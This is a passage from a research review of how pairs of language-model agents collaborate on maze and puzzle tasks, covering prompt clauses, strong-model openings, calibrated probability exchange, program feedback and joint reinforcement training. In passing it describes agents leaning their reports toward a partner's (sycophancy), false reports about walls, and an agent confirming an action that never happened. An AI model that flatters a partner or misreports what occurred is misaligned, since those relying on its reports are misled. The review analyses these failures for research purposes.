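Sun and colleagues conclude that each family has its own bottleneck: recomputing for spatial tasks, sources for relational tasks and the question for constraint satisfaction. But the results in the table may fit a simpler pattern. Removing the recomputing clause did the most damage over all tasks, and in the relational and constraint-satisfaction families it did about as much damage as removing the supposed bottleneck. Most of the margins within a family are too wide to rank the other clauses confidently.

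Removing the combined-view clause made almost no difference, which is surprising because integration was the best single predictor of the gap in ordinary dialogues. An agent that retraces a path has to use both maps anyway, so the recomputing clause may have the same effect. The combined-view clause's wording may also have weakened it, because it first requires the summary in the message before the proposal, then makes a proposal invalid unless the summary appears in the same turn.

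#### Fewer turns, more text

The average dialogue length fell from 18.2 turns to 15.9. Most of the reduction came from spatial tasks, where the average fell from 36.0 to 27.3. On one maze variant it fell from 65.9 to 21.4. Relational dialogues got slightly longer.

Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the clauses don't work just by making agents talk more. The agents didn't take more turns, but they did write 43% more text, going from 7,854 to 11,246 characters per dialogue. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the extra written reasoning rather than from what the clauses ask for. Testing a prompt that only tells agents to write longer messages would help separate the two explanations.

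The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Sun and colleagues report an average rise of 0.079 in the pairs' score in the ablation results, but a rise of 0.037 (from 0.402 to 0.439) in the comparison of dialogue lengths. They do not reconcile the figures or name the models they used for this test. Pairs of all eleven models averaged about 0.62 without the clauses, so a starting score of 0.402 suggests that the test relied mainly on weaker models. A pair of gpt-5 agents had much less to gain, since it scored only 0.06 below a solo agent.

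### Relay inference: a strong model for the opening

In the maze game, many mixed pairs did better when the stronger model spoke first. Davidson and colleagues asked whether the stronger model had to stay after the opening. They imagined a company whose agent must work with another party's agent, which runs on a cheap model. To save money too, the company could open with an expensive model and then switch to the cheap one, or start with the cheap one and call in the expensive model if needed.

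To compare these plans, they generated dialogues between a strong and a weak model, and others between two copies of the weak model. They then froze the first *K* turns, with *K* set to 2, 4, 6 or 8, and swapped one of the speakers:

| Plan | Who writes the first *K* turns | Who continues |
|---|---|---|
| Strong opening | A strong and a weak agent, alternately | Two weak agents |
| Late rescue | Two weak agents | A strong and a weak agent |

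The strong model was o3, and the weak ones were gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Each combination of models and relay point had at least 100 rollouts. With *K* = 2, o3 wrote one message, its partner replied, and a second copy of the weak model took over from o3 at turn 3. This copy received o3's message as part of its own history, so it continued as if it had written the message itself.

A single message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both weak models. Having o3 open the conversation helped more than having it step in later, and stepping in helped less the longer the weak agents had been talking.

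#### Why the opening matters

Because o3 had seen only its half of the map, its opening message could not contain a complete solution. Davidson and colleagues credit the coordinate system and starting point that o3 set out, which left the weaker models with little to do but follow instructions.

The message also contained a copy of o3's map, which may have mattered just as much. With that copy, the partner has both halves of the maze, much like the solo agent that receives two partial maps. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter could have o3 set up the coordinates without sharing its map. An experimenter could also test whether o3 is needed at all by having a program write the opening, with numbered rows and columns and an exact copy of the map, and checking whether it works as well.

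Davidson and colleagues suggest that o3's rescues failed because it imitated the style of the existing dialogue, as it did when gpt-4.1-mini opened. Rescuing is also harder than opening because a rescuer inherits every move the weak agents have agreed on, while a strong opener starts with a clean position. If one of those moves went into a wall, the game was already lost under the rules. If the weak agents had lost track of their position, o3 had to work it out from their messages.

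#### What it costs

A strong model that writes only the first message uses few tokens because it has no dialogue to read. In a dialogue of 30 turns with 100 tokens per message, a strong agent that stayed throughout would write 15 messages, or 1,500 tokens, and read 21,000 tokens of earlier messages in total. If it left after the first message, it would write 100 tokens and read only its instructions. These figures leave out hidden reasoning, which can add many tokens for a model such as o3.

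The saving depends on the company's agent speaking first. If the other party's weak agent opens, the company's agent has to rescue a conversation already under way. The method also needs a weak model that can build on a good start, and Davidson and colleagues tested only two such models, each paired with o3 on mazes. Stronger models have appeared since. Pairs of gpt-5 agents already solved nearly every 6×6 maze without help, so on a task this easy the relay is mainly useful for improving the results of cheap models.

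### Probabilities in place of proposed moves

Shi and colleagues replaced the conversation with numbers, whereas prompt clauses and strong openings try to improve it. Each agent reports the probability that each of the four moves is correct. This can preserve information that is lost when an agent only proposes a move, as their theorem about Alice and Bob shows. But the partner can use the numbers only if they are calibrated, meaning that moves given a probability of 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time.

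#### How a distorted number misleads

Shi and colleagues describe two common distortions with one formula. If an agent's honest estimate is *p* and its partner has just reported *q*, the agent reports

report = 0.5 + *c*(*p* − 0.5) + *λ*(*q* − 0.5)

The factor *c* is above 1 for an overconfident agent and below 1 for an underconfident one. The factor *λ* measures how far an agent shifts its report towards its partner's last report, which is a form of sycophancy. An honest agent has *c* = 1 and *λ* = 0.

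In the earlier example, Alice reported 0.70, and she knew that Bob's honest answer would be either 0.85 or 0.55, depending on a bit only he could see. Suppose it is 0.85, but Bob is underconfident, with *c* = 0.5, so he reports 0.675. If Alice takes this for the nearest honest answer, 0.55, she gets Bob's bit wrong. When her own last bit is +1, she then puts the probability that 1 is correct at 0.45 and chooses 0, although the true probability is 0.95.

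#### The correction

The remedy is to learn how each model's reports go wrong and correct them before the partner sees them:

1. The first agent reports its probabilities for mazes whose solutions the experimenters know.
2. A small neural network learns to turn those reports into probabilities that match how often each move was correct.
3. The second agent receives the corrected report and gives its own.
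4. Another small network learns to correct the second agent's reports, using both the raw report and the corrected one that came before it. This lets it detect leaning as well as over- or underconfidence.
5. The process repeats for each later round.

The networks see only the probabilities, never the maze, so they can't add facts that the agents failed to convey.

Shi and colleagues first tried this on small models they trained from scratch on mazes. Exchanging probabilities raised the share of mazes solved over four rounds, while exchanging moves did not. Performance collapsed when the researchers deliberately distorted the probabilities, but a correction that accounted for the previous report restored nearly all of it.

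They then tried the correction on four commercial models: GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and the older GPT-4.1-mini. They fitted it on 100 mazes and tested it on 30 others, with 10 rollouts each. Uncorrected probabilities were no better than proposed moves for three of the models and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. The correction at least doubled all four models' success rates after four rounds, compared with uncorrected probabilities.

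The doubled success rate may reflect only a modest improvement on each move. These mazes run from corner to corner, so a route has at least ten moves, and one wrong move ends the attempt. If each move were correct 80% of the time, independently of the others, a pair would finish about 11% of ten-move routes. At 86%, it would finish about 22%. The corrected pairs still did far worse than the small models trained on mazes.

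#### A much simpler correction

The layout of the mazes explains part of the gain. Since every route led from the top left to the bottom right, the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A correction could do well just by giving less weight to "up" and "left".

Shi and colleagues checked this with a simple rule. Whenever a model favoured up or left, the rule replaced its report with equal probabilities for down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rule worked about as well as the trained correction, so a large part of that model's improvement had little to do with communicating uncertainty. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule after several rounds. Mazes with random starts and goals would be a better test, because no direction would be a safe guess.

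Another way to obtain probabilities is to ask a model the same question ten times and count its answers. This needs no training data but takes ten times as many responses. For GPT-4.1-mini, it worked about as well as the correction, but for GPT-5.4-nano it was no better than asking for the probabilities directly. Shi and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4-nano's result to the cases in which its ten answers differed. In those cases, the most common answer was right much less often than its share of the ten suggested.

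#### Are numbers better than conversation?

Pairs that could send unrestricted messages in this set-up solved almost no mazes, but this doesn't show that numbers are better than conversation in general. At each step, an agent saw its own map, the moves so far and only its partner's latest message, so it could no longer see a description of its partner's map sent a few messages earlier. Losing earlier messages does little harm when agents exchange probabilities, but a conversation depends on them.

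The two models that Shi and colleagues tested with unrestricted messages were also small. In the original game, where the whole dialogue stayed available, gpt-5 pairs solved nearly every maze. Replacing conversation with four numbers could easily make a strong model perform worse when it has a full record of the dialogue.

The experiment also has no agreement rule, since the last speaker decides after a fixed number of rounds. Agreement loops, missing consent and early stops cannot occur, so the experiment cannot show whether calibrated probabilities would prevent them. An agent in the original game could attach a probability to each proposal, which would at least show its partner when a check was most needed, but this is still only a suggestion.

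### Feedback from a program

Agents in the maze game learn about their progress only from each other. *AsymPuzl*, from December 2025, tested the effect of having a program tell agents how they are doing. In this puzzle, one agent, Alice, knows only the order of several shapes, and the other, Bob, knows only the colour of each shape. The program keeps a working answer for each agent, makes the changes that agent requests, and ends the game when both answers are correct.

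The table shows the percentage of five-shape puzzles that same-model pairs solved with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback given to each agent | GPT-4o | Claude-3.5 | OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 67 | 53 |
| Whether its own answer is correct | 47 | 73 | 93 |
| Which of its own positions are wrong | 63 | 87 | 100 |
| Whether both answers are correct, as one verdict | 40 | 73 | 90 |
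| Whether each agent's answer is correct | 80 | 83 | 90 |
| Which positions are wrong in each agent's answer | 57 | 37 | 97 |

Pairs of GPT-5 and Claude-4.0 agents solved every puzzle under all six conditions, and pairs of GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.2-11B agents solved none.

More detail about an agent's own answer helped, but details about its partner's answer could do harm. When the program also told both agents which positions in each answer were wrong, the success rate fell from 83% to 37% for Claude-3.5 pairs and from 80% to 57% for GPT-4o pairs. A likely reason is that Alice can't see Bob's working answer, so she can't interpret being told that his third position is wrong. OSS-120B handled the same details without trouble. Each percentage comes from 30 puzzles, so the drop for GPT-4o could be due to chance, but the drop for Claude-3.5 is too large for that.

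Feedback can also replace communication instead of improving it. Bob already knows the five pairs of shape and colour and only has to put them in order. If the program marks which positions are wrong, he can keep the correct ones and shuffle the rest. With random shuffling, he would need five attempts on average, and the limit was ten turns, so he could often finish his half of the puzzle without reading any of Alice's messages.

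This kind of feedback also requires a program that knows the answer. Programmers often have automated tests that serve a similar purpose, but two agents planning a route through an unfamiliar building have nothing to check their plan against until one of them reaches a wall.

### Letting software keep the rules

The program in *AsymPuzl* also keeps track of each agent's working answer and decides when the game is over, two jobs that cause trouble in the maze. The study has no version in which the agents do these jobs themselves, so it can't show how much the program helps.

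The same idea suggests three changes to the maze game. They are proposals here, since the maze studies did not compare them with the original rules:

| Change | Failure it should prevent | Failure it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| The program records each agreed move and shows both agents their position | Miscounted moves and separate positions | False reports about walls |
| A move counts only when one agent names a square and the other sends an acceptance naming the same square | Agreement loops and doubtful consent | Acceptance without checking |
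| The dialogue ends only when both agents send the completion phrase from the same recorded square | One agent stopping early | Both agents stopping early |

Suppose agent A sends "PROPOSE (1,2)" and agent B replies "ACCEPT (1,2)". The program moves the marker, tells both agents that they are at (1,2), and waits for a new proposal. If A then replies "I agree, let's move to (1,2)", nothing happens, because the marker is already there. The exchange that confused the agents at the start of the game now has only one meaning. The acceptance names the act it refers to, as an agreement does in FIPA's formal definition.

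A program can check that B sent an acceptance, but not that B looked at its map. Evidence from other tasks suggests that this limit is serious. The humanoid in the simulated house sent a message labelled "CONFIRM" about a kettle that nobody had moved. In Srinivasan and colleagues' programming teams, a rule that a reviewer must approve all work did not reliably bring teams up to the level of a single agent. If the accepting agent had to list the next few squares from its own map, the program could compare that list with the map, but only if the program also had a copy.

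Strict formats can cause new failures, because a weak model may break them, as Qwen3.5-2B did in most of its clembench games. A program could reduce these failures by sending an invalid message back to the model with an explanation and letting it try again.

Whether these changes are desirable depends on the purpose. A company that runs both agents has little reason to let them argue about whether a move has happened. A company cannot impose such rules on an agent that another party runs. For researchers who want to know whether two unfamiliar agents can work out a procedure for themselves, the changes would remove what they are trying to measure.

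### Training models to work together

All the changes described so far leave the models unchanged. Davidson and colleagues argue that developers should train models to collaborate instead of hoping that the ability emerges from other training. Earlier researchers had trained models to work with people, with language models simulating the people, but it is unclear how much of that skill carries over to working with another agent.

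In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two agents together using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. Both agents received the same reward for their combined result. The usual approach rewards each agent separately, so a developer has to work out what each one should contribute.

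For each task, the two agents produce a group of *G* joint results. The training program compares the reward *R* of each result with the group's average:

advantage = *R* − (*R*₁ + … + *R*_G) / *G*

If four joint results earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so the last result has an advantage of 0.3 and the first has an advantage of −0.3. Training then makes both agents more likely to write what they wrote for the last result and less likely to write what they wrote for the first. After training, each agent works from its own prompt.

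The agents were two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. In one task, they summarised online posts, with one agent writing a short summary and the other a longer one. In the second, they wrote an introduction to a research paper from its abstract, with one covering the background and the other the methods and experiments. The table shows the average reward as a percentage of the possible range:

| Method | Summaries | Introductions |
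|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 36.7 | 44.9 |
| Two untrained agents, no messages | 23.2 | 59.6 |
| Two untrained agents, the second reads the first's text | 21.7 | 87.7 |
| Two untrained agents, one round of discussion | 22.3 | 76.6 |
| Two agents trained together, no messages | 94.5 | 93.1 |

The trained agents scored highest on both tasks. They could write at the same time, so they took about half as long as the untrained agents that read each other's work.

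The comparison favours the trained agents, though, because they had trained on the measure that produced the scores. That measure rewards suitable lengths, similar vocabulary and linking words such as "however", but does not assess whether a summary is accurate. On the summaries, most of the improvement over two untrained agents without messages came from the structure score, which covers the length of each text and the ratio between the lengths. It rose from 25.9 to 98.7 because the agents had learned to write texts of the right relative length, a real but narrow form of coordination. On the introductions, untrained agents scored within six points of the trained ones when the second agent could read the first one's text.

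Liu and colleagues' trained agents also never had to agree on anything. They wrote in parallel, without proposals, acceptances or a joint decision to stop. The method could in principle be applied to the maze, with the weighted outcome as the shared reward, but it is unknown whether agents would learn to check each other's maps. They might learn to exchange maps in the first two messages, which would solve most of the problem. But a reward based only on the route would give them no reason to follow the agreement rule.

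Agents that train only with each other may also develop habits that other agents don't share. Davidson and colleagues describe this problem in older reinforcement-learning systems, whose agents invented signals that worked for one task and one set of partners. Two maze agents could learn to count rows from the bottom without saying so, and would then fail with a partner that counted from the top. Training each model with a changing set of partners would penalise such habits, since the model would lose points whenever a partner didn't share its unstated convention.
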